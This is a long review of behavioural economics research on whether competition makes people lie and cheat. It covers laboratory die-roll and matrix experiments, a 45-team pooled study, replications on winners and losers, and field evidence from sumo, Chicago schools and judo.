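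An employer considering a contest needs to compare it with the individual version instead. The estimated share of liars was only five percentage points higher in the contest, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 18. Dato and colleagues rightly say they cannot conclude that competition leads to more lying when the money is the same. They would have needed about 3,000 people in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small. They did not rerun the individual version in 2024.

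Lying was an estimated six points lower with a bystander than in the individual version, but the difference could be due to chance. Concern for the loser may therefore explain why the net effect of competition was so small, but the experiment doesn't establish that people felt much concern.

Dato and colleagues expect, plausibly, that the desire to win is stronger outside the laboratory, since beating a stranger at a die roll is a small achievement. But they also note that people may worry more about harming a colleague in a promotion contest than an opponent in professional sport, so the net effect of competition at work could be larger or smaller than in their experiment.

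### Other explanations for the extra lying

People may have lied more in the contest than in the bystander version because they cared less about a rival, who could also lie, than about a bystander, who could not. Suppose a participant has no desire to win, but φ is 0.1 for a rival and 0.4 for a bystander. Her thresholds are 45p in the contest and 30p in the bystander version, so she is more willing to lie in the contest. Her threshold is highest in the individual version, at 50p. This explanation would have been ruled out if people had lied clearly more in the contest than in the individual version, but they did not.

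Dato and colleagues partly answered this by asking another 303 people how socially appropriate each report would be after a LOW roll, with a £2.50 bonus for matching the rating of a randomly chosen partner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap between the ratings of an honest report and a lie was 1.02 in the contest, 1.01 in the individual version and 0.79 in the bystander version. The gap was larger in the contest than in the bystander version, which suggests that people don't think it more acceptable to lie to a rival than at a bystander's expense. However, these ratings measure what people think others would approve of, which may differ from how much they care about the person who loses.

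Contestants may also have wanted to avoid losing rather than to win. In the model, both motives have the same effect, because the decision to lie depends only on how much better winning feels than losing. Dato and colleagues favour the desire to win as the explanation, partly because people who expected more lying from others were more likely to report HIGH, which fits one variant of their model. But they warn that people who lie may also overstate how many others do. On average, contestants thought that 57% of those who rolled LOW would lie, while an estimated 36% did.

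An ordinary dislike of losing money is a less likely explanation. Lying reduced the chance of getting only 20p by 50 percentage points in all three versions, so people who dislike losing money should have been equally tempted to lie in each.

### Larger lies but no more liars

Participants could report only LOW or HIGH, so the experiment could not detect a change in the size of their lies. In a preregistered experiment with 765 people who interacted in real time, Molnar and Paolacci (2024), *Competition increases the magnitude of dishonest reporting*, found that competition made lies larger but not more common.

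Someone on a piece rate knows what a lie will earn, but a contestant may lie and still receive nothing. To separate this uncertainty from rivalry, Molnar and Paolacci compared competition with two schemes that had no rival, one with a certain reward and one with an uncertain reward. People told larger lies under competition than under either scheme, and the difference was greater for the scheme with the uncertain reward. This suggests that uncertainty by itself makes people tell smaller lies. If so, comparing a tournament with an ordinary piece rate understates the effect of competition.

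Experiments could disagree partly because some count liars while others measure the size of their lies. Suppose 40 people in 100 lie with or without competition, but their average lie is two points without it and four points with it. Competition then doubles the total number of false points without changing the number of liars. The maze experiment in Barcelona produced a similar, though much less certain, pattern.

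However, a lie can earn more under one scheme than another even when their rewards are equally uncertain, so Molnar and Paolacci's result doesn't establish on its own that people lie for the sake of winning.

### A rival who can cheat

A contestant may also lie because she expects her rival to. Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2022), in *Competition, Information, and the Erosion of Morals*, tested this and found that a tournament increased lying only when both contestants could cheat.

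Participants in Lyon rolled a die 24 times in private and reported the colour of each roll. Blue was worth nothing, yellow one point and red two, so an honest person would average one point per roll. Under the piece rate, each point earned €0.18. In the tournament, the member of each pair with the higher total earned €0.36 per point and the other earned nothing. In a one-sided tournament, only one member of the pair rolled a die. The other watched a video of each roll while the computer reported the result, and both members knew this. In some pairs, the members saw each other's reports after every roll, and in others they saw them only at the end.

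The 2021 working paper by Benistant and colleagues gives the averages for the people who could lie.

| Pay scheme | Points per roll, feedback at the end | Points per roll, continuous feedback | Claimed the maximum, feedback at the end | Claimed the maximum, continuous feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 1.22 | 1.34 | 5% | 1% |
| Tournament, both can lie | 1.55 | 1.51 | 27% | 10% |
| Tournament, one can lie | 1.32 | 1.32 | 7% | 10% |

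Over 24 rolls, people on the piece rate with feedback at the end claimed about five more points than an honest group would have scored. In the two-sided tournament, where both players could lie, they claimed about 13 more. In the one-sided tournament, they claimed about eight more, the same as under the piece rate with continuous feedback. When the two kinds of feedback are pooled, people lied significantly more in the two-sided tournament than under either of the other schemes (p < 0.001), while the difference between the one-sided tournament and the piece rate could be due to chance (p = 0.282).

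Benistant and colleagues conclude that most of the extra dishonesty comes from the fear of losing an unfair competition. But a rival who can lie also changes how much money a large lie earns. Over 24 rolls, an honest rival averages 24 points and reaches 32 only about 3% of the time. Someone who reports 32 against an honest rival is therefore nearly certain to win, and the average total in the one-sided tournament was about 32. Against a lying rival who reports 37, someone who reports 32 earns nothing, while someone who reports 38 earns €13.68. The same six extra points would earn €1.08 under the piece rate. People who cared only about money and expected their rivals to lie would have good reason to tell bigger lies in the two-sided tournament.

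Money alone does not explain what contestants claimed. The winner of the one-sided tournament still earned twice as much for each extra point as someone on the piece rate, so contestants could have raised their pay by claiming far more than 32 points, yet most did not. They may have stopped once they felt sure of winning, or felt worse about beating someone who could not lie.

The finding is also less secure than the main comparisons suggest. When the researchers controlled for age, sex, attitude to risk and other characteristics, the two-sided and one-sided tournaments no longer differed significantly if the two-sided pairs had continuous feedback. Only about 30 people could lie in each of the one-sided conditions. In a follow-up with 102 new participants and continuous feedback, people averaged 1.55 points per roll in the two-sided tournament and 1.46 under the piece rate, a difference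 that chance could easily produce (p = 0.348). Before every roll, participants in the follow-up also guessed what others would report. Benistant and colleagues suggest that this question made people compare themselves with others and so lie more, especially under the piece rate.

### Watching the other person's reports

Continuous feedback increased lying under the piece rate (p = 0.035) but not in the tournament, possibly because people on the piece rate tended to learn from it that others were less honest than they had assumed. In the follow-up, before seeing any reports, people on the piece rate underestimated how often others would report red on the first roll by about 19%, while those in the tournament overestimated it by about 4%.

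Continuous feedback did not raise the average in the tournament, but it brought rivals' totals much closer together. The average standard deviation within a pair was 2.9 points when contestants could follow each other's scores and 8.0 when they could not. Under the piece rate, the figures were 3.7 and 5.8. Contestants who could see the score could claim just enough to stay level or ahead, while the rest had to guess how much was enough, which may be why more of the latter claimed the maximum. Continuous feedback also made lying increase over time, both in the two-sided tournament and under the piece rate.

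### Experiments that find no response to a rival's honesty

Dato, Feess and Nieken (2019), in *Lying and reciprocity*, examined how people respond to a rival's lies. In their contest, one player reported before the other, and the second player received varying information about whether the first had lied. They ran it online with a large sample and again in the laboratory. The second player's willingness to lie did not depend on whether the first had lied or might have lied, a result they stress in the working-paper version. They had expected people to treat a dishonest rival less kindly, and they call the result surprising.

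Dannenberg and Khachatryan (2020), in *A comparison of individual and group behavior in a competition*, varied whether individuals or groups made the decisions, whom they competed against, and whether the competitor could cheat. According to Dato and colleagues, a rival's ability to lie made no significant difference to individuals in this experiment either. But Dannenberg and Khachatryan found much more cheating when groups competed with each other, and groups reacted strongly to the other group's ability to cheat. They attribute the difference mainly to what groups and individuals expected of their competitors. The result for individuals may be a poor guide to the behavior of companies and research teams, which usually make decisions in groups.

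Differences in how the contests paid winners may explain why individuals responded to a rival's ability to lie in Lyon but not in the 2019 experiments. In the 2019 contests, a lie earned the same amount whatever the rival did. In Lyon, a rival who could lie raised the total a contestant needed to win. If that is the reason, people respond to a dishonest rival mainly when his lies change what they must report to beat him, not because his dishonesty relieves their guilt. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in the number of rolls, the participants and the size of the payments.

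The 2019 result also helps answer the unresolved objection to the 2024 experiment, that people may have cared less about a rival because he could lie too. If so, they should have lied more in the 2019 experiment when the first player could lie, and they did not. The desire to win is therefore a more likely explanation for the gap between the contest and the bystander version, although people might still care less about any opponent than about a bystander.

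### Moral awareness

Another possibility is that people absorbed in competing fail to notice that they face a moral choice. *Competition and cheating* compares this explanation with the desire to win, using five experiments and a field study with students and working adults in India and the United States. The results favoured reduced moral awareness. Competition had less effect on people whose image of themselves as moral came to mind more easily, and on people who felt more moral elevation, the uplifting feeling of seeing someone else do good.

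These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Dato and colleagues, whose design shows that people lied more against a rival but doesn't show what they were thinking. The ratings of social appropriateness can't show that either, because people asked to judge a lie have to think about whether it is wrong, while a contestant trying to win may not.

What people were thinking is harder to establish than whether they cheated. Researchers can randomly assign people to compete, but if they measure moral awareness by asking about it, people who have already decided to cheat may play down the moral side. What they were thinking matters in practice because a well-timed reminder could help someone who has overlooked the moral question but would do less for someone who has considered it and still wants to win.

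### Personal rivalry

The desire to win may also depend on who the opponent is. In *Whatever it takes*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) use "rivalry" only for relationships in which competing against a particular opponent matters more psychologically than the prize alone would justify. Earlier research found that these rivalries are stronger between competitors who resemble each other, meet repeatedly and have had close results. One competitor may see another as a rival without the feeling being mutual.

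In the 2024 model, facing a personal rival raises w and leaves the money unchanged. Suppose the participant who would pay 40p for the pleasure of beating a stranger would pay £2 to beat an old rival. With φ still at 0.2, the guilt needed to keep her honest rises from 56p to £1.20. If she also cares less about the rival's losses than about a stranger's, the guilt needed rises further.

Kilduff and colleagues combined an archival study with a series of experiments and found that rivalry was associated with more unsportsmanlike behaviour, more deception and greater willingness to use unethical negotiating tactics. Their analysis suggests that people facing a rival feel that their status and self-worth are at stake and focus more on beating the opponent, which makes them more willing to break the rules. As a business example, they cite British Airways' admission in a 1993 libel case that it had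 run a "dirty tricks" campaign against Virgin Atlantic, which included stealing confidential data and telling Virgin's customers that their flights had been cancelled.

Kilduff and colleagues also mention a study with the opposite result, in which salespeople who saw their markets as more competitive were less inclined to behave unethically. They argue that earlier research often failed to record whether competitors had any history with each other, which could help explain such conflicting results. The experiments by Dato and colleagues paired anonymous strangers, so they are probably weak evidence of how far people will go to beat a familiar opponent. Archival data have a different weakness, because competitors who become rivals also tend to be similar and evenly matched, and evenly matched competitors have more to gain from a small act of cheating even if they feel no rivalry.

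## Pooled evidence, replications and behaviour after the contest

Personal rivalry may partly explain why studies of competition disagree, but each research team also designs its own contest and its own measure of bad conduct. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured how much those choices matter by having 45 teams test the same question at the same time, with participants from a single pool.

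### Forty-five experiments on one question

The organisers invited researchers to design a short online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each design had to include a group that competed and a group that did not, pay real money, and avoid deceiving participants. The teams decided what to count as competition and as moral behaviour. They submitted 95 designs, and the organisers chose 50 at random. Four of the chosen teams never delivered working software, and a fifth team's design would not run on Prolific, the recruitment site, so 45 designs remained.

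In January 2022, 18,123 people completed the experiments, about 400 for each design. The organisers randomly assigned them, in batches of four, to 90 groups, two per design. The teams had registered their analyses beforehand, and the project reported every result. This is an advantage over an ordinary meta-analysis, which tends to overstate effects because it pools whatever earlier researchers chose to publish.

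In the pooled data, people behaved slightly less morally when they competed. Cohen's d was −0.085 (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022) using each team's own analysis, and −0.086 (−0.144 to −0.027) when the organisers analysed every experiment in the same way. The organisers had set a strict threshold for significance, p < 0.005, which the second estimate met (p = 0.004) and the first narrowly missed (p = 0.008).

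This effect is less than half the size that researchers conventionally call small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the control group behaves more morally than a random person from the competition group about 52% of the time. If 30% of people would lie without competition, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 34%.

### A matrix task with a bonus for winning

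One of the cheating experiments gave participants five minutes to solve as many matrices as they could and then let them report their own scores. Everyone earned £0.10 for each matrix they reported. In the competition group, participants earned an extra £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen other participant. The researchers measured cheating as the reported score minus the true score.

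Any extra cheating in the competition group could come from the larger financial gain rather than the rivalry, as in most comparisons of a tournament and a piece rate. If a participant had solved five matrices and their rival reported eight, claiming nine instead of five would earn the participant an extra 40p in the control group and an extra £1.10 in the competition group.

Other teams instead measured whether participants used money to help or harm others. In one design, participants positioned sliders on a screen, and in the competition group the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In another, participants received symbolic medals for their rank in a group of four and could then pay a small amount to raise or lower the other members' earnings.

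Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants, and four fitted none of these groups. The misconduct could help someone win in 26 designs but not in the other 19. The pooled figure therefore averages the effect of tournaments on cheating to win with the effect of competing on how people treat others when their behaviour can no longer affect who wins, so it does not estimate the first effect alone.

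### How much the design matters

The 45 results differed far more than chance would explain. In the teams' own analyses, at the usual 5% threshold, competition significantly worsened behaviour in eight experiments and improved it in two, with no clear effect in the other 35. If the teams had worked separately, some could have published evidence that competition makes people behave worse, and others that it makes them behave better.

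Results can vary because researchers study different people, analyse their data differently or design different experiments. Random assignment removed differences between people, and the standardised analysis removed most of the differences between analysts. The variation that remains after allowing for chance is design heterogeneity, which is variation in the true effect across reasonable experiments that test the same hypothesis. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, even in experiments large enough to rule out chance.

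A new experiment of the same size would also have its own sampling error, which averaged 0.108 in this project. The two sources of uncertainty combine as

√(0.108² + 0.169²) = 0.200.

About 95% of new experiments should therefore give a result between −0.48 and 0.31, which is within 1.96 × 0.200 of the average. If sampling error were the only source of variation, the range would be −0.30 to 0.13.

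Recruiting more people for the same design helps only a little, because even an unlimited number would leave a range from −0.42 to 0.25. Running more designs helps much more. An 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.085 would take about 44 designs with 400 people each, almost exactly the size of this project. If every design had the same true effect, 13 would be enough.

### Looking for the cause of the variation

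Huber and colleagues classified the designs by the kind of moral behaviour measured, whether winning paid money, and whether the behaviour could help someone win. Together, these features explained only 3% or 6% of the variation in true effects, depending on the analysis.

This is weak evidence that the features don't matter. With 23 cheating designs and 22 others, the project could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.17 or more between the two kinds, which is twice the average effect. Features may also matter only in combination. The organisers illustrate this with a simulation by Breznau and colleagues, in which results depended on 23 known choices of analysis. A statistical model that included all 23 still explained at most 16% of the variation, because the choices affected one another.

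The quality of the designs did not explain the variation either. Before the experiments ran, each team rated ten other designs from 0 to 10 for how informative they would be, and across all 45 designs these ratings had no significant relation to the results. The lower-rated half produced some evidence that competition worsens behaviour, and the higher-rated half produced no clear effect. The pooled effect could therefore come from poor experiments, but the higher-rated half may also have had too few experiments to detect an effect reliably. If its results varied as much as those of the whole set, an average effect of 0.085 would be significant at the 5% level only about half the time.

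Uneven dropout is a better reason for caution. In four designs, the share of people who quit before the end differed noticeably between the competition and control groups, so the people who remained may not have been comparable. Across the other 41 designs, the estimated effect is about −0.065.

One could also object that the results vary because the question is too broad. In Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*, a member of one of the teams suggests that the question may have no proper answer without a particular context. Huber and colleagues reply that earlier researchers drew equally broad conclusions from a single narrow experiment, as Falk and Szech did from their mouse market. Both points seem right. A narrower question, such as whether a larger prize spread increases lying in a two-person contest, should have a more stable answer, but a researcher who has tested one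 kind of contest should not draw conclusions about competition in general.

### Online strangers and small stakes

The organisers told the teams to keep their experiments to 15 minutes. Participants received £1.30 for taking part, and the average bonus could not exceed £1.70. They competed against anonymous strangers, so they had little reason besides the money to care about the result. The project therefore provides little evidence about contests between familiar rivals or for prizes that could change a career.

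The same designs might also produce larger standardised effects in a laboratory, where behaviour varies less for unrelated reasons. This could partly explain why the maze and grid experiments implied d values of about 0.4 and 0.7. Other possible reasons are small samples, selective publication and the larger sum that a well-chosen lie could earn in those tournaments.

It is unclear how far the results apply to other kinds of people. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, uses 86 earlier projects to separate variation caused by the population from variation caused by the design and the analysis. It reports that design and analysis each matter at least as much as sampling error, and that the population matters less. If so, findings from online participants should apply fairly well to others. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *measuring population heterogeneity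 requires heterogeneous populations*, find this claim puzzling and argue that any such judgement depends on which populations researchers sample. Their objection matters here because 39% of the participants in the 45 experiments were students, and researchers can learn little about executives from such a sample.

Huber and colleagues recommend finding out which features matter by varying them systematically while holding everything else constant. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) describes a project roughly like this on games in which people contribute to a common pot. The researchers spread their experiments evenly across many combinations of group size, game length and other settings, trained models on the results, and tested the models' predictions in new experiments.

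Nobody seems to have done this for competition and cheating, and no pooled test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced the 2023 estimate. A related meta-analysis, *Academic Cheating, Achievement Orientations, and Culture Values* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024; journal issue of December 2025), covers how students' goals and cultural values relate to academic cheating.

### Do winners cheat more afterwards?

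Competition might also change how people behave after it ends. Schurr and Ritov (2016), in *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior*, reported that winners were less honest than losers in a later, unrelated task.

Scientific American's *How Winning Leads to Cheating* describes the procedure. Students estimated how many signs had flashed across a screen, and the researchers gave earbuds to those they said had estimated best. They had chosen these winners at random, so winners and losers should have been similar in skill and honesty. The researchers then paired the students at random. One student in each pair shook two dice under a cup with a spyhole and took as many shekels, out of 12, as they claimed to have rolled. The other only watched and received the rest.

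The winners took 8.75 shekels on average and the losers took about 6.5, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *The Science Behind Dishonesty*. Honest students would have averaged seven. In other experiments, people also claimed too much after recalling a competition they had won, but not after winning a lottery or meeting a fixed target. Schurr and Ritov suggest that beating other people makes winners feel entitled to more.

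In a commentary on the paper, Wu, Blue and Clark (2017) point out that it offers no direct evidence for this explanation. People who recalled winning reported a greater sense of entitlement, but the paper did not report a test of whether that feeling led them to cheat. Wu, Blue and Clark think a rise in testosterone after a win is a strong alternative explanation, though nobody had measured testosterone in these experiments.

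Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, raised more basic objections. Schurr and Ritov had compared the winners with a group that had not competed, but only 23 people in that group rolled the dice, and detecting even a medium amount of cheating with 80% probability would take 34. Schurr and Ritov had also recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Winners and losers were assigned at random, but comparing them cannot show whether winning made people less honest or losing made them more honest.

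The winners almost certainly cheated, since luck with the dice is unlikely to explain what they took. An honest group of about 23 people would average between six and eight about 95% of the time. It is less certain that they cheated because they had won.

### A larger replication

Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 259 students in Britain, whom they assigned at random to win, lose or do the same visual task without a contest. In each session, one trained helper deliberately scored zero and another got everything right, so a participant's result depended on which helper they faced. Everyone then rolled two dice and took 25p for each point they claimed.

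In a second, online study, 275 students tossed their own coins ten times and reported the number of heads. One student in 20, chosen at random, received £5 for each reported head. Two of the groups had not competed. In one, a false report cost only the experimenters money. In the other, it cost another participant money, as it did for the winners and losers.

| Group | Average points claimed from two dice (honest average 7) | Average heads claimed in ten tosses (honest average 5) |
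|---|---|---|
| No contest, experimenters bear the cost | 8.11 | 5.31 |
| No contest, another participant bears the cost | not tested | 5.88 |
| Losers | 8.15 | 5.68 |
| Winners | 8.50 | 5.73 |

People cheated in every group, but the differences between groups were small enough that they could be due to chance. When the two studies are combined, using the better-matched control group in the second, winners cheated about 0.04 standard deviations more than people who had not competed (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.26). The gap in the original experiment was about 0.66 standard deviations, so the replication rules out an effect that large but not a small one.

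Winners claimed almost as much in the replication (8.50 points) as in the original experiment (8.75). The two experiments differ mainly in their other participants, who seemed honest in the Israeli original but cheated nearly as much as the winners in the British replication. The original experiment was small, so its losers and comparison group may have looked more honest than they were.

Colman and colleagues offer another possible reason. In Israel, the students who received the remaining shekels had not played the dice game, and winners may have thought it more acceptable to take money from people who had done nothing to earn it. If so, the original effect would apply only in unusual circumstances.

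The choice of control group could also have changed the impression the online study gave. Winners claimed more heads than people who could cheat only the experimenters, and slightly fewer than people who could cheat another participant. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The replication did not support the entitlement explanation. Winners scored no higher than the others on a questionnaire about entitlement, and people with higher scores did not cheat significantly more. However, the questionnaire measures a lasting trait and could miss a brief feeling of entitlement after a win. Low concern about inequality was the only trait clearly associated with cheating, and the correlation was small (0.14).

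### Do losers cheat more afterwards?

One team in the pooled project found the opposite pattern from Schurr and Ritov. According to Medical Xpress, its participants played a number-guessing game in pairs and then an individual game that tested their honesty. Competition had a small overall effect (d = −0.1) that was not statistically significant. When the team analysed winners and losers separately, only the losers had become less honest (d = −0.34).

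This would help explain why the average effect of competition is so small, since a two-person contest has only one loser. Intuitively, people who feel unfairly treated would also try to make up for it. But the team found the pattern in an exploratory analysis, after seeing that the main result was unclear, and such findings often shrink or disappear when researchers repeat the experiment. If about 100 participants lost and 200 did not compete, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.6 to −0.1.

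The earlier replication by Colman and colleagues gives further reason to doubt the losers-only finding. When its two studies are combined in the same way as for the winners, losers cheated by 0.05 standard deviations less than people who had not competed, and the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 0.17. The tasks were different, so the finding could still be true of number-guessing games, but there is little reason yet to treat it as a general rule.

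A third possibility is that men and women react differently. *Gender differences in post-competition honesty* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which nearly 400 German students spent a minute counting zeros in small grids. Some earned six points for every correct grid. Others competed in pairs, with the winner earning 11 points per grid and the loser one. Each student then had a new partner and saw 16 closed boxes, each containing a different way to divide 200 points between the two of them. Students had to report the amount in the first box they opened, but they could look in the others and report a better amount.

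About 30% of the students lied, and competing beforehand made no clear difference overall. Among women, 29% lied after the piece rate and 20% after the contest, while among men the shares were 32% and 38%. The gap between men and women after the contest was statistically significant (p = 0.005). But that doesn't show that competition caused the gap, which would require evidence that men and women changed by different amounts. The evidence for that was only marginally significant and disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, confidence and other characteristics. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer's maze experiment had instead suggested that women cheat more under competition, although there the cheating took place during the contest itself.

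### When the contest is repeated

In many workplaces, people who have just won or lost a bonus soon compete for the next one. Necker and Paetzel studied this with 379 participants in Hamburg, who did the matrix task in two rounds against different opponents. After the first round, participants learned whether they had won, but not what anyone else had reported.

Losers cheated more in the second round than in the first, while winners tended to cheat less, and the difference between these changes was statistically significant. Losers also increased their effort more than winners did. It made no clear difference whether people faced a random opponent in the second round or one with the same first-round result.

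Necker and Paetzel also tested whether recognition changes these reactions. In some sessions, the experimenter called the winners to the centre of the room after each round and gave them plastic gold medals in front of the losers. In other sessions, participants learned their final rank among four people. The cash prizes stayed the same. Losing and winning had similar effects with and without the recognition.

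The researchers say that their results contradict Schurr and Ritov's, but the two experiments tested different things. A contestant who loses at the matrix task has a practical reason to exaggerate more next time, because her last report was too low to win, even if she is no less honest by character than before. In Schurr and Ritov's experiment, the students in Israel rolled dice after their contest had ended, so taking extra shekels could not change its result. Losing could therefore increase cheating in the next round of the same contest without affecting people's honesty elsewhere.

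Necker and Paetzel's own explanation is that people set themselves a goal and try harder, honestly or by cheating, when they fall short of it. In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had won the first round and lost the second were more satisfied with that loss than other losers were, perhaps because they had already met their goal. The researchers regard this as only suggestive.

The higher report won the first round, so contestants who exaggerated heavily were more likely to win. Some of these winners would probably have exaggerated less in the second round whatever the result, and some losers who had exaggerated little would probably have exaggerated more, because extreme behaviour tends to be followed by more ordinary behaviour. First-round opponents were assigned at random, so it is fairer to compare people who made the same report and won or lost only because of whom they faced.

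If the effect of losing is real and applies to larger contests, an annual competition could lead to more cheating over time, especially if it has one winner and many losers. Necker and Paetzel warn employers and research institutions about this, but they tested only two rounds, each with as many winners as losers.

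## Field evidence from sport, schools and science

Necker and Paetzel's contestants competed twice for a few euros. Wrestlers, teachers and scientists respond to the same incentives for years, with their careers at stake, so their behaviour better shows the effects of large and lasting rewards. But outside the laboratory there is usually no record of what an honest result would have been, and people who cheat rarely admit it.

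### Inferring cheating when nobody confesses

One way around this is to look at a threshold where the reward jumps. Honest results should vary smoothly across it, so too few results on one side and too many on the other suggest manipulation. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn’t Everything*, trace the idea to Quetelet, who studied the recorded heights of French conscripts in 1846. The army's minimum height was 1.57 metres, and too many men measured less than that, while too few measured between 1.57 and 1.597 metres.

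Researchers can also compare behaviour before and after a new rule changes the reward or the penalty. This works best if the rule leaves some people unaffected, because their behaviour shows what would have happened without it.

Neither method separates cheating from honest effort. A student who needs one more mark to pass may revise harder, which would also produce an unusual number of results just above the threshold. The most convincing studies therefore test for a further pattern that cheating would cause but effort would not.

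Much of this evidence also comes from settings where people had to reach a fixed standard rather than outrank others in a tournament. Such evidence can show how people respond to a reward without showing how they respond to competing with others.

### The eighth win in sumo

In each of sumo's six annual tournaments, 66 elite wrestlers fight 15 bouts each. Those who win at least eight rise in the official ranking, which determines their salaries, and the rest fall. An ordinary win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11. Duggan and Levitt roughly estimate that each place is worth $3,000 a year. A wrestler who enters his last bout with seven wins therefore has about $33,000 a year at stake, while an opponent who already has eight wins has only about $9,000. Both would be better off if the opponent agreed to lose for a payment between those amounts.

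Duggan and Levitt analysed more than 32,000 sumo bouts from 1989 to 2000. Wrestlers finished with exactly eight wins 26% of the time and seven wins 12% of the time. If every bout were a coin toss, each share would be 19.6%. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, even compared with other bouts between the same two men. The excess was about 15 points on day 14 and 11 points on day 13, with no clear excess on day 11. If fixing explains the whole excess, about half of these last-day bouts were fixed, because an evenly matched wrestler wins half of his honest bouts and all of those fixed in his favour.

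When a wrestler won a bout he needed to win, he lost his next meeting with the same opponent about 10 percentage points more often than the pair's surrounding bouts would suggest. Wrestlers who had lost such a bout showed no similar drop. This pattern fits the repayment of a favour better than it fits wrestlers trying harder when more is at stake, because extra effort in one bout gives a wrestler no reason to do badly in the next.

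The extra wins also disappeared in the three tournaments most affected by media coverage of match-fixing allegations. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt men met and one needed the win, he won 26 percentage points more often than usual. Bouts involving a supposedly clean wrestler showed no significant excess. The accusers may have based some of their judgements on the same results, so their lists are not entirely independent evidence, but that would hardly explain the pattern of returned favours.

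Duggan and Levitt also expected more fixing between wrestlers who met often, and less by wrestlers about to retire, who had little time left to return a favour. Neither estimate was statistically significant, and the first was in the opposite direction to their prediction. They also calculate that wrestlers gave back only about two-thirds of the extra wins at the next meeting. That seems too little to make losing on purpose worthwhile, so they suspect that wrestlers also paid each other cash, though they have no evidence of it.

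Wrestlers were under pressure to fix bouts because they needed to reach a set number of wins, and fixing a bout required the opponent's cooperation. Competition between the two wrestlers seems to have prevented it. The extra wins disappeared when the opponent was in contention for one of the tournament's cash prizes, and Duggan and Levitt found no sign of returned favours after bouts that both wrestlers needed to win. Sumo is therefore strong evidence that people cheat when one more win brings an unusually large reward, but not that rivalry makes them cheat.

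### Altered test papers in Chicago

In 1996, Chicago began putting a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. A school that did not improve could be closed and its staff dismissed or reassigned. The city also began requiring pupils in certain grades to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics before moving up. The pressure again came from thresholds rather than rank, because a school could meet these standards whatever other schools in the city did.

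Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had raised pupils' scores by cheating, for example by changing their answers. They had every answer that pupils gave in the city's annual tests from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes. One sign of cheating was a large gain in a class's scores that did not last. If g is the rank of the class's gain this year, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and h is the rank of the same pupils' gain the following year, the measure is

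g² + (1 − h)².

A class whose gain is at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th percentile next year scores 1.71. If a good teacher produces the same gain this year and the pupils progress at the median rate next year, the class scores 1.15.

The other sign was a suspicious set of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can arise by chance, and in most classes the two were almost unrelated. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, however, the share with extreme score changes rose sharply, and Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating. Suppose the trend among ordinary classes implies that 60 of 1,000 classes with highly suspicious answers should also have extreme score changes. If 260 do, about 200 probably cheated.

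They estimated with this method that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of the four tests each year, depending on the cutoffs. The true share is probably higher. When they tested the method on real answer sheets, changing six answers to correct ones for half the students in a class, it caught the cheating less than 60% of the time. When a good teacher had produced a gain of the same size, it wrongly flagged the teacher only 2% of the time.

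In 2002, the city let them retest more than 100 classes under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gain in points since the previous year, first on the official test and then on the retest a few weeks later.

| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
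| No large gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Unusually high scores tend to fall on any retest, and pupils may not try as hard the second time. But the classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept nearly all of their gains, so these explanations cannot account for the falls in the suspected classes. Few field studies of cheating have such a direct check on their method. The city later used the results to discipline teachers, principals and other staff.

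Jacob and Levitt found no significant overall rise in cheating after the new rules. Cheating rose mainly in classes with weak pupils, where the thresholds mattered most. In a class one standard deviation below average, one policy increased the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, both large increases from an average of 1.1%. (The paper's text and its table match these estimates to opposite policies.) Classes with strong pupils showed no significant change, so a general rise in dishonesty is an unlikely explanation.

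Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and less common in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have had to alter two different tests. None of the elementary schools on probation was closed and restaffed during the period, so the threat was enough to change behaviour.

### Penalties in judo and fouls in football

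A judo fight has one winner, so it is closer to the contests in the laboratory. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter's *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2012) studied a rule change that reduced the punishment for minor fouls. A fighter who bends back an opponent's finger to break his grip, or defends too much, receives a penalty called a shido. Until 2009, the first shido gave the opponent the lowest score in the sport. The judo federation then abolished that score, so the first shido became only a warning. Two penalties still gave the opponent the same score as before.

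Across all 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 world championships, the share of fighters with no penalty fell from 66% in 2007 to 42% in 2009, and the average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Penalties had been falling before the change, so a continuing trend does not explain the rise.

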